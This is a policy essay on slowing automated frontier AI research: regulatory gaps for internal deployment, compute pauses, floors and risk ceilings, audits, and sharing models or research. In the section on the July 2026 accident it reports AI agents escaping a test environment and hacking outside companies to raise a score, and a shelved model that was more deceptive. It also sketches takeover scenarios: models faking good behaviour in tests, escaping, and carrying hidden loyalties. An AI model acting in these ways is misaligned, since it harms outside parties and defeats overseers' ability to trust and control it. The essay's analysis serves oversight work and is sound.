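*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* examined three laws and one bill as they stood in January 2026. They require companies to assess and report risks, but none sets a minimum age for the models used in research.

The EU's AI Act probably reaches furthest. It covers a company that puts an AI system into service "for own use", and its exemption for scientific research should not protect a company speeding up development of a commercial product. But no one has tested these readings. Regulators receive detailed reports only on models that a company places on the market, while for a purely internal model they mostly get a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

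California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and to send regulators a confidential summary every quarter. Developers must also review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines that word, so a company could argue that a few hundred researchers running a model day and night are still experimenting with it. Regulators get the summaries without the underlying test results and cannot check them independently. Amodei's waiting period is also about three months, so it could begin and end between two reports.

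The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill, has a larger gap. It would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but it would ban non-compliant models only when they leave the developer's custody. A company could use such a model internally for years, and officials might never know to ask about it.

SB 27 would go much further. Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill in California on December 8, 2026. It would impose a research lag from April 1, 2027, along with a cap on computing power. It would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. During the lag, they could train and evaluate a new model, sell it to customers and use it for safety and security, but not to automate frontier research. The bill doesn't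 yet specify how long the lag would last.

Lifland and colleagues support the bill, and have advised one of its sponsors, but they worry most about its exemption for models trained with fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Training methods are improving so fast that a new model below that threshold can probably beat the larger, several-month-old models that the lag would allow, so companies could use the smaller model for their research. The bill also delays independent checks of companies' reports until October 2028 and gives the regulator no power to audit them before then. For the first 18 months, the regulator would largely have to rely on companies to report truthfully which models their researchers were using.

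## Slowing frontier research by compute limits, pauses and risk limits

A research-use cap restricts which models a company's researchers may use, but not how many experiments they may run. The AI Futures Project's August proposal contains three other limits: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, and a ceiling on risk. The group would start with the pause because it is the easiest to enforce, then move to the others as the government learned how to run them. It would use either the minimum shares or the nine-month cap, but not both.

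### A pause that sends every chip to customers

Under the simplest version of the pause, each frontier company could use its chips only to answer outside customers' requests, and any chips not needed for this would sit idle. The company could not train a model, run experiments or have AI agents write its research code. But it could still earn money by selling the models it already had.

The group sees two weaknesses in a pause on training. A company that knows a pause is coming can generate training data beforehand and store it. Its engineers can also keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models, which doesn't require a training run. The group therefore treats the pause as a stopgap until the government has a rule that lets training resume.

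A pause keeps the leading company in front. In the two-company example, neither company would gain points, so the gap would stay at 10 instead of growing by 5 a year. The follower could not close it, however good its ideas were. But the leader would benefit much less from being ahead. Its researchers could not use the best model to build a better one, and its chief executive could not use it privately to plan a takeover, because neither use serves a customer. On paper, a pause does more to prevent exclusive access inside a company than any of the other limits.

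However, a government agency is an outside customer too, so a company could obey the pause while giving its best model only to officials. The pause would therefore also need a rule about which customers get access.

The end of a pause could matter as much as the pause itself. The AI Futures Project warns that under an international agreement, countries could build up chips they aren't using for research, and that progress could be extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. The same could happen on a smaller scale after a domestic pause. The company with the most chips and the best stored data would benefit most, and could end up with a larger lead than it had before the pause.

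### Floors for customers and safety research

The compute floors would let research continue with far fewer chips. In the group's main example, a company must use at least 70% of its computing power for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. It may donate the safety share to outside nonprofits. That leaves at most 5% for capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable and includes training runs, experiments and AI agents.

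The safety floor would start much lower, at perhaps 5%, so that companies would do little harm even if they secretly spent all of it on capabilities. Companies would publish their results and code by default, with exceptions agreed in advance for things like code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more. Once the arrangement was producing safety research without too much capabilities progress, the government would raise the floor. It would also test the companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust both floors if capabilities were rising too fast or too slowly.

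For its projections, the group assumed that the floors would begin when AI fully automates software engineering, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. The group also assumed that the safety research would produce some ideas useful for capabilities, worth as much as another 5% of computing power.

In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimated in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a simpler rule, starting sooner, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. From January 2027, companies could use no more than 15% of their computing power for capabilities research. Larsen and Dean don't think a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable policy. The delay is much longer than the two months Lifland expects from Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait, although the two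 estimates are for different milestones.

Equal percentage limits keep the companies in the same order. The table below shows three imaginary companies with 100,000, 60,000 and 5,000 chips. Each starts by using 64% of its chips for capabilities research, the share in Larsen and Dean's made-up example. The smallest company is exempt from every rule because it is not at the frontier.

| Rule | Leader's research chips | Follower's research chips | Small company's research chips |
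|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 64,000 | 38,400 | 3,200 |
| At most 15% for capabilities | 15,000 | 9,000 | 3,200 |
| Floors of 70% and 25% | 5,000 | 3,000 | 3,200 |
| At most 9,000 chips per company | 9,000 | 9,000 | 3,200 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 | 3,200 |

Under either percentage rule, the leader still has five research chips for every three of the follower's, and the follower needs longer to reach the leader's present level, as it does when both companies work at half speed. A fixed number of chips per company would remove the leader's advantage in research computing, so it is the better rule for someone worried about one company dominating the others. The AI Futures Project lists absolute limits as an option without recommending one, perhaps because its aim is to slow the frontier and a percentage limit does that well enough.

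The exemption has an even larger effect. Under the 70% and 25% floors, the small company has more research chips than the follower, which owns twelve times as many chips in total. The exemption would help newcomers catch up, but the rule would need the same terms against outsourcing that a research-use cap needs.

A 70% floor is also easier to meet for a company that already has hundreds of millions of users. A research company with few customers would have to sell access at a loss or leave most of its chips idle. More chips for customers should mean lower prices and fewer usage limits. The companies that served them would earn more and could buy more chips, so after a few years the leader might own a larger share of the total than before.

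How much a floor burdens a company depends on what the company gives up. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move computing power from research to serving customers. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, notes the cynical explanation that Meta is better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs.

The think tank IFP proposes a conditional slowdown. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research were dangerous and set thresholds for them. If companies crossed a threshold, they would have incentives to move computing power and staff from that research to other work, such as serving customers and building new applications. Until then, they would give up nothing, which makes the plan easier to accept but allows the leading company to extend its lead.

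### A ceiling on risk

Compute floors slow both dangerous and harmless research. In August, the AI Futures Project thought that, in principle, the best rule would limit the danger directly.

The government would appoint several outside risk assessors and give them employee-level access to every frontier company. Each assessor would estimate the chance that a company's work over some coming period would lead to an existential disaster. The government would average the estimates, giving each assessor the same weight for every company. A company whose average exceeded the ceiling would have to lower its risk, for example by slowing down, withdrawing a model or switching to a safer design.

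In the group's example, getting from Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at almost everything would take 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The assessors think regulation could lower this to around 40% without losing the US lead over China. With three frontier companies, that means allowing each a risk of about 1% a month. The group admits that this is an enormous risk. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

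Limiting the total risk from all companies could discourage competition. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, and the risks are independent, the total risk is about 42%. With six companies, it would be 66%. A regulator trying to hold the total at 40% would have to reduce each company's allowance whenever a new one reached the frontier. Existing companies would then have a reason to keep newcomers out, and the regulator might agree with them. Slowing down doesn't solve this by itself, because three companies running the same monthly risk for 30 months would reach a total of 60%.

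The group preferred a risk ceiling for two main reasons. First, limiting research by a fixed percentage of computing power gains most of the extra time early, when AI is less capable. The group would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can do more of the safety research. Second, a risk ceiling rewards specific precautions. If a company caught its model trying to pass its own goals to the next model, a risk ceiling would give it a strong reason to switch the model off, while a compute floor would let it keep running the model on the remaining 5% of its chips. Companies might also agree to use safer methods that were ten times less efficient, because that would lower all their risk scores.

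By November, the group was arguing against relying on this kind of rule for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a version in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them for approval. Westover expects this to lead to "safetywashing", in which companies continue to act dangerously but with the auditors' approval. A rule that stops only dangerous deployments would also not prevent thieves from stealing a company's methods before it deploys anything.

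Westover would start with blunter rules instead. Companies might have to use only models at least six months old for AI research, or cut their spending on research computing to 10% of its level at the end of 2026, or to zero. If the 10% limit were based on each company's own past spending, though, it would preserve the companies' 2026 ranking in that spending, and a company that had spent little by then could never catch up.

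A risk ceiling could narrow the gap between the leader and its followers. The leader's models are the most capable and therefore probably the most dangerous, so it should reach the ceiling first, while a follower with weaker models could keep going. But the first company to prove its models safe can also resume first. That proof takes researchers, computing power and well-documented procedures, which a rich company can afford more easily than a small one with an equally safe model. As long as the science is as immature as Westover says, assessors may also favor the company that argues its case best.

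According to Lifland, who disagrees, Amodei would rather block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security than cap compute. Such a policy would suit Anthropic, which Amodei says has tried to get AI companies to compete on safety. His preference may be sincere, but Anthropic's interest in the policy is a good reason to let someone else choose the thresholds.

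### Time for everyone else

The best argument that slowing down would limit the concentration of power is that it would give people outside the AI companies more time to respond. Leicht points out that legislation becomes difficult when passing a bill takes longer than a model generation, and that a great deal could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. People defending computer systems have a similar problem if they are still dealing with Mythos when an open-weight equivalent appears. Slower frontier research would help all of them, even without new rules about how safe a model has to be.

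Leicht also thinks slowing down could prevent a much harsher reaction. If progress frightens politicians when nobody has a workable plan ready, politicians may shut down one or two companies, ban new models or take control of AI away from the private sector. A modest early limit could therefore leave the government with less power over AI than a later, panicked response would.

Outsiders can use the extra time only if they can see what the companies are doing. Compute floors help a little because companies would publish safety research under them and might also publish figures on how they use their chips. A pause mostly keeps the leader ahead for longer, and reveals nothing to outsiders, unless the government also requires companies to disclose their unreleased models.

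### From a letter to a White House accord

Calls for a pause predate the present dispute. In 2023, more than 1,100 people signed an open letter demanding an immediate halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, as ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported. The same year, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed "coordinated pausing", in which all developers would stop certain work if one company's model failed a test for dangerous abilities. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because researchers could not have learned much about the risks from such weak models. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

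An accident in July 2026 changed the discussion. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

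A week later, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the letter about slowing automated research. Its initial 1,134 signatories included Amodei and other senior figures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for a slowdown, because every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They did not ask for a slowdown itself, so people could sign even if they disagreed about when or whether to use the tools. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorsed the request but would have gone somewhat further.

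In his September essay, Amodei turned the request into three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic promised to do this even if its competitors did not. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

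Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow down without asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wanted product liability, rather than government approvals, to discipline AI companies. Karpf, by contrast, asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, while agreeing that an unrestrained race was likely to lead to the worst outcomes.

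The White House largely decided that it should. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Better internal controls might make it harder for a few executives to misuse a model, but a voluntary agreement like this does not change the gap between companies.

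Amodei asked for binding law at the end of November. His second essay outlines five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and pacing the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test it. The government could block internal training as well as public releases.

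Officials could use that last power against a company they disliked, and Amodei again asks for protection against arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because people know so little about how to measure the risk. Under the plan, as quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), states could pass stricter laws in most areas and companies would remain liable for harm they caused, so officials in Washington would not have the only say.

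By December, the companies were asking for more than the administration had been willing to impose. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. Vice President JD Vance said AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

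### When one company holds back

OpenAI gave the clearest example of a company restraining itself. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

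The decision probably set OpenAI back, because Anthropic released new versions of Fable before and after the abandoned launch. But OpenAI was close behind Anthropic again in November with GPT-6.2 Astra, despite having skipped a release.

Shelving a release is also different from pausing research. It keeps a model from customers but doesn't necessarily stop staff from using it or learning from it. A rule based on this case would need to cover internal use as well.

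Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. Lifland estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or perhaps slightly more, because the company's other research continues. Staff can use the six weeks to improve the training method before pretraining begins.

Voluntary restraint also depends on the people in charge. The day after Reuters reported the shelving, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Both reports can be true, since a company may become more careful after an accident, but competitors deciding whether to slow down too would want better evidence than a change of attitude.

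### Checking that a company has slowed down

Larsen and Dean want companies to provide that evidence by publishing how they use their chips. A company would log who ran each job, on what kind of chip, for how long, and whether the results fed into training. It would then convert its use of different chips into a common unit. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs by whether they helped make future models more capable, and work that served both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities. The company would publish the share of chip use in each category, and an independent auditor would check the figures.

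Such an audit could miss a cluster of chips that the company left out of the log, or a "customer" that was really a research partner. Leicht thinks limits on computing power are fairly easy to game. Even accurate figures wouldn't show how much a company had achieved with its chips. If its researchers found a much more efficient training method, the frontier could advance sharply while research computing stayed at 15%.

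Capability tests would detect that jump if assessors could test internal models. The AI Futures Project suggests keeping some tests private so that companies can't train for them. But assessors can only test a model that already exists, and the company's researchers may have been using it for weeks by then. Tests also can't show whether the jump came from breaking a compute limit or from a good idea.

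Embedded evaluators could investigate both. In Amodei's plan, they check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Their main weakness is speed. Leicht warns that if AI systems rapidly build their own successors, even people inside the company may not know whether the work is safe. Evaluators also depend on what the company lets them see, and may grow sympathetic to the colleagues they work with every day.

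Whistleblowers can report what a company hides from its evaluators. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviewing employees and protecting whistleblowers might suffice to enforce compute floors if the penalties were harsh enough. But as AI takes over more of the research, fewer employees will be able to notice what the company is hiding.

Technical checks depend less on people. Secure hardware can certify which program ran on a chip, and devices attached to a data centre's network can measure how its computers are used, though these devices may expose customers' data. The AI Futures Project considers embedded auditors enough for a domestic scheme but wants to develop stronger tools for international ones.

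All of these methods except whistleblowing give outsiders regular access to the leading companies' secrets, which the outsiders could pass to competitors or the government. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI auditors, whose memories the company could wipe after each inspection. But an auditor built on the inspected company's model might share that model's hidden loyalties, so a competitor's model would be safer.

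## Opening the leaders' models and research to others

Embedded evaluators and auditors would see a leading company's models and methods in confidence. Three proposals would go further and let rivals, or everyone, use them. Supporters of these proposals want to shrink the leader's advantage by sharing its models and methods, instead of restricting outsiders' access or capping the leader's research.

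Under *internal model transparency*, a company that uses a model in-house must also let researchers at the other leading companies use it, though the weights stay on the company's servers. If this rule had applied in February 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Google could have used Mythos Preview as soon as Anthropic's staff did.

Under *release before internal use*, which Patel and Brinton suggest, a company could use a new model to build the next one only after releasing it to the public. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay by a member of the AI Futures Project, calls this the best policy for models that can do all or nearly all AI research.

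Under *total research transparency*, companies would publish their algorithms, code and experiments, and keep secret little more than the weights and some of the training data.

### A research model that rivals can use

The argument for internal model transparency is that it would weaken companies' incentive to automate their own research. Suppose Anthropic has the best coding model and Google DeepMind has the best model for science. Anthropic could use its coding model to build a better science model, overtake DeepMind, and then do the same in other fields. A company that doesn't automate its own research therefore risks losing in every field. But if DeepMind could use the same coding model, Anthropic's strength in coding would give it no advantage in science, and DeepMind might win by adding data that Anthropic lacks. Companies already guard their tools for this reason. In August 2025,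 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models because OpenAI staff were using Claude Code ahead of the launch of GPT-5.

In the two-company example, sharing the leader's model raises the follower's gain from 15 to 20 points a year, which holds the gap at 10 points. If better data also let the follower's researchers add 11 points a year unaided instead of 10, the follower would gain 22 points a year and catch up in five years. With only its own model, it would gain 16.5 points a year and keep falling behind.

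Whether companies would also invest less in research models depends on why they want them. Suppose that building one takes two months of a company's work away from its products, and that using one saves five months. The table shows the net gain in months for two companies, A and B.

| Who builds a research model | Companies keep models private | Companies must share models |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |
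| Only A | A 3, B 0 | A 3, B 5 |
| Both | A 3, B 3 | A 3, B 3 |

If models stay private, each company does better by building one, whatever the other does. If models are shared, A gains three months by building one but falls two months behind B, which benefits without building. A won't build if it cares only about its lead, but if it mainly wants better products to sell, the three months still make building worthwhile, although A would rather B did the work.

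The proposal's author admits that coding models earn a lot of money, so companies would have a reason to build them even without a research advantage. At least one company would probably do so. In the example, the faster company then gains five months, compared with three when both build privately. This fits the author's further caveat that sharing would probably speed up AI overall in the short term by bringing lagging companies back into the race.

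More serious contenders could also make each company hurry. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Two companies take about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four take less than 15 months, with an 81% chance, because each has more rivals it could beat to the commercial prize. The paper's inputs are illustrative, and sharing models would weaken the race as well as add contenders. But the race would continue, because companies would still compete on private algorithms, data and chips.

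Internal model transparency therefore looks better as a way to stop one company from dominating than as a way to slow AI down. Someone must still decide which companies are on the list. A short list would give a few companies the best research models and leave out start-ups and universities.

### What equal access would take

A company could formally comply and still keep its rivals out, for example by charging prohibitive prices. Making it charge its own researchers the same price wouldn't help, because that money never leaves the company. A regulator would have to tie the price to the cost of running the model. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) proposes barring model providers from unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality. The proposal is meant to protect start-ups that build applications on these models, but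 rival developers would need the same protection, because a company short of chips will tend to serve its own staff first.

A company might also serve rivals a weakened version of its model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's hidden safeguard. An auditor could use a fingerprint of the weights to check that rivals were getting the same model, but this would not detect a changed prompt. It would be better to send identical research tasks through the company's internal system and its rivals' connection and compare the results.

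Rivals may hesitate to use the leader's model even if they have access. To get help with training code, OpenAI's engineers would have to send it to Anthropic, which stores prompts and responses from its best models for 30 days. Unless a neutral firm ran the model or Anthropic kept no records, Anthropic could learn a lot about its rivals' research from their questions.

Timing could matter more than any of this. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay mostly about safety researchers outside the companies, uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to show why a fixed delay does more harm as progress accelerates. The figures are rough projections of how many times faster AI makes software research.

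| Projected date | With the best internal model | With the best model from 3 months earlier | With the best model from 6 months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

On these projections, a rival with a three-month-old model would work at about 70% of the leader's speed in June 2028 but only 5% in May 2029. The 2029 figure depends on an explosive acceleration that many researchers doubt. But if anything like it happened, a sharing rule with a three-month grace period would barely help rivals just when the leader's advantage was most dangerous.

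### Publishing the research itself

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a future in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan also aims to spread power across more companies and countries.

Total research transparency is central to the plan, and *AI 2040 transparency plan* explains how it would work. Companies would train models only in special research data centres, where nobody, including the companies' own researchers, could look directly at the weights. Code, prompts and the AI systems' written reasoning would go into a second database, and anyone could request material from it. The public could also buy computing time inside the data centres and run the same experiments as the companies'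 staff.

To protect the weights, the data centre would send out only about one megabyte of data per second. At that rate, copying out a model with a trillion parameters (about two terabytes) would take 23 days, even using the whole connection. Everything sent out would also be copied to a public database, so other people would have a chance to notice if the weights were being taken.

The algorithms would spread quickly, including to secret projects that ignore the agreement. The group guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full publication. If researchers worked behind a security barrier and auditors published redacted reports, it expects 47% would still leak, because people remember what they have worked on. Only confining the researchers and cutting off their communications would reduce this to about 14%. The group stresses that it has no security expertise, but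 if these guesses are roughly right, ordinary secrecy protects much less than companies might hope.

Publishing research would change incentives more than sharing models would, because companies could no longer profit much from finding a better algorithm first. The group's example is "neuralese", a design in which a model reasons in numbers that people can't read instead of in text. Many researchers would prefer to avoid it, but each company has a reason to explore it in case a rival does. If everyone could see everyone else's research, a company could safely avoid neuralese.

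Gan's model gives the ideal version of this argument. For three racing companies, it uses the AI Futures Project's figures of 18 months and a 75% risk of catastrophe. If each company immediately publishes every capability finding, they voluntarily slow to the pace that is best for them jointly, which takes 69 months and carries a 6% risk. They slow down partly because no company can get ahead, so speed no longer wins the commercial prize. Sharing also changes how each company weighs the danger. Without it, a company that speeds up alone gets the whole benefit of arriving early but counts only a third of the danger it adds. With shared research, the benefit and the danger of its extra effort shrink together.

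These results shouldn't be read as a forecast. At the slower pace, companies would devote 0.06% of their computing power to capabilities research, compared with 50% when racing. Gan also leaves customer revenue out of the companies' goals, so the model can't be used to answer the objection that they would build better AI systems to sell. Gan assumes the racing speed and then calculates how strong the contest must be to explain it. Gan adds that the result weakens if companies publish late or keep some research private, and that the model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also read the findings.

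Full publication does more than the other two proposals to limit power inside companies and governments. A chief executive who wanted to give a model secret loyalties would leave evidence in the published training records. If a company complained that a regulator was persecuting it, judges and the public could look at the evidence themselves. For example, if the US government and Anthropic had been required to publish their evidence in June 2026, outsiders could have judged whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous.

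In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee likes the idea of full transparency but notes that it would wipe out most of the leading companies' intellectual property and give away much of the US lead over China. The AI Futures Project expects leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose such transparency. The group also worries that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, since they couldn't hide the results.

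Some critics make the more basic objection that publishing research speeds it up. Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, greatly helped the company's competitors. Published methods could also make existing open-weight models more dangerous, and nobody could withdraw those methods if the policy turned out to be a mistake. The plan partly addresses these concerns by limiting how fast companies may improve their algorithms. Without those limits, or with an agreement that covered only some countries, publication could easily do more to speed up AI than to slow it.

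Rivals may be able to stop racing without access to a company's models or code, however, if they can see how capable its unreleased models are. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each choose to move only as fast as safety research does. Each holds back because the other would start racing if it saw cheating. When firms can see only released models, a firm that cheats can build a lead before the other notices. If safety research moves at 60% of the firms' top speed and models are released after a six-month delay, that lead is equivalent to 2.4 months at full speed.

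The longer it takes to detect cheating, the more tempting it is to cheat. If the danger is low, the firms won't hold back together even when detection is very quick. If the danger is high enough, they can hold back together however long detection takes. In between, restraint lasts only if detection is quick. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could speed up detection, which would hurt companies far less than publishing their research.

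More openness doesn't always help, though. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, considers firms that aren't sure whether their rival is willing to stop at all. Faster monitoring can make each firm wait to see the other stop first. Once detection becomes fast enough, stopping early works again. A modest improvement in transparency could therefore make a voluntary slowdown harder, even if a larger improvement would make it easier.

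### Holding back release while research continues

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that withholding a model from the public can increase the danger if the company keeps using the model to build a stronger one.

The essay covers takeovers by an AI with its own goals and by an AI that serves a few people. In both cases, an AI inside the company helps to build a successor powerful enough to take over, which the company then releases. Refusing to release the successor may come too late, because the AI doing the research has largely determined its goals by then. The successor might also fake good behaviour in tests, outmanoeuvre the people trying to delay it, or escape, and competitors would be pressing the company to release it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) similarly argues that tests just before release can't catch a model that misbehaves during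 training or internal use.

Delaying public release leaves everyone outside the developer with weaker AI. Courts, journalists and rival companies don't know what the best model can do, and they can't use it to defend themselves. The essay argues that giving access to selected partners, as Project Glasswing did, misses most of the benefits of public release. It tentatively recommends against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use.

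This argument is persuasive for AI that does nearly all of a company's research, but less so for Mythos Preview, which the essay argues should have been released soon after training. The essay is probably right that the model posed little risk of a global catastrophe, but an early release would have deprived defenders of the head start that Glasswing gave them.

The essay also criticises laws that take effect mainly at release. The EU's AI Act requires risk assessments and other precautions for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations before companies can offer them in Europe. California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report on catastrophic risks before they release a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and New York's RAISE Act will require the same from 2027. Proposals to make developers liable for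 serious harm could also discourage release, because a model that only the company uses is less likely to harm outsiders directly.

That criticism is only partly fair. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the California, New York and European rules cover risks from internal use too. A company can also write a risk report while it tests a model, so the reports needn't add much delay. The long delays the essay cites from 2026 came from Anthropic's own decision and from government intervention, not from these laws. But the laws let a company start using a model for research while the public waits. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* contrasts this with the rules for medicines, where companies must submit detailed plans before trials begin.

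The essay concedes that delaying releases might be a useful first step toward delaying internal use. The debate moved in that direction later in the year, with Amodei's waiting period and SB 27.

### Misuse as the price of wider access

The more people can use a model, the more of them will try to do harm with it. The size of this risk depends on how access is opened. Internal model transparency would extend access to researchers at a few known companies. Total research transparency would keep the weights secret and log AI use in dangerous fields, but hostile groups would learn how to train better models of their own. Public release gives the finished model to anyone who can pay, so it depends most on safeguards.

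*Beware delaying public deployment* predicts that delays will reduce misuse in the short term. It says the effect over the next one to five years is unclear, because the public includes defenders, who learn from each model what the next might do. A company could in principle always give selected defenders better models than the public had. But if a much stronger model were then stolen, or released after a change of policy, everyone else would face several years' worth of new dangers at once.

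The balance between attack and defense differs between hacking and biology. A model that finds a flaw in a program helps the attacker and the programmer equally, and the programmer can send a fix to every user within days. Blocking requests to find flaws therefore hurts defenders too. For cybersecurity, it makes sense to give defenders a short head start and then release the model widely.

Biology favours attackers more than cybersecurity does, because nobody can update human bodies like software, and a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software fix. According to the essay, however, refusals work better in biology, because blocking dangerous requests gets in the way of fewer defenders. A developer can release a model for almost every other use and limit help with engineering viruses to specialists whose work it has checked. Biology is therefore a reason for narrow, lasting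 restrictions, but a poor reason to keep a whole model private.

AI research is harder to classify, because the same help can produce a safer model or a more dangerous one. The essay says faster AI research is plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, since rivals could use a released model in their own work or copy it by distillation. It suggests blocking such uses, as Anthropic does with Fable. The public would still have a strong assistant for strategy, law or cybersecurity, which would help against a small group trying to seize power. But only the leader could use its best model to build the next one. Someone mainly worried about one company getting too far ahead of the rest should prefer internal model transparency, which would give rivals help with AI research without offering it to everyone.

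## What the limits cost in capability progress

Making researchers use an older model can slow progress slightly or greatly, depending on how much of the research AI does. In the two-company example, the nine-month cap slowed the leader by a fifth, but that figure depends on made-up multipliers. Measurements from 2026 allow a rough estimate, though they differ on how much AI contributes.

### The price of an older model

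Suppose AI can speed up a share *p* of a company's research and makes that part *s* times faster, while people do the rest at their old speed. For research as a whole,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project used to take 100 days, half of them spent on work that AI now does ten times faster than people. The project now takes 50 + 5 = 55 days. With an older model that is only four times faster than people, it would take 50 + 12.5 = 62.5 days, so research would slow by 12%. The slowdown would be much larger if AI could speed up most of the work.

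| Share of research AI can speed up | Days with the newest model (10 times faster) | Days with an older model (4 times faster) | Research slows by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 62.5 | 12% |
| 75% | 32.5 | 43.8 | 26% |
| 90% | 19 | 32.5 | 42% |
| 100% | 10 | 25 | 60% |

The formula assumes that the fast part of research can't replace the slow part. In practice it sometimes can. A researcher might run many cheap experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. A July note by Thomas Kwa, published by METR (2026), allows for this with a more general formula:

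speed-up = [βg<sup>σ−1</sup> + (1 − β)]<sup>1/(σ−1)</sup>

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, g is how much faster AI makes coding, and σ measures how easily code can replace other work. If σ is 0, code can't replace other work, and Kwa's formula reduces to the simpler one. As σ approaches 1, the speed-up approaches g<sup>β</sup>. In that limit, the older model slows research by 37% instead of 12% when β is 50%, and by 56% instead of 42% when β is 90%, because researchers have come to rely more on the work that AI sped up. The value of σ for AI research is unknown, and Kwa says that others at METR disagree with the note's assumptions.

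METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes closest to directly measuring how much slower research is with an older model. METR randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Everyone had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of people with Opus 4.6, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, and progress on that task is easy to measure by timing the script. The difference might be smaller for work that is harder to judge.

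### How much of the research AI does

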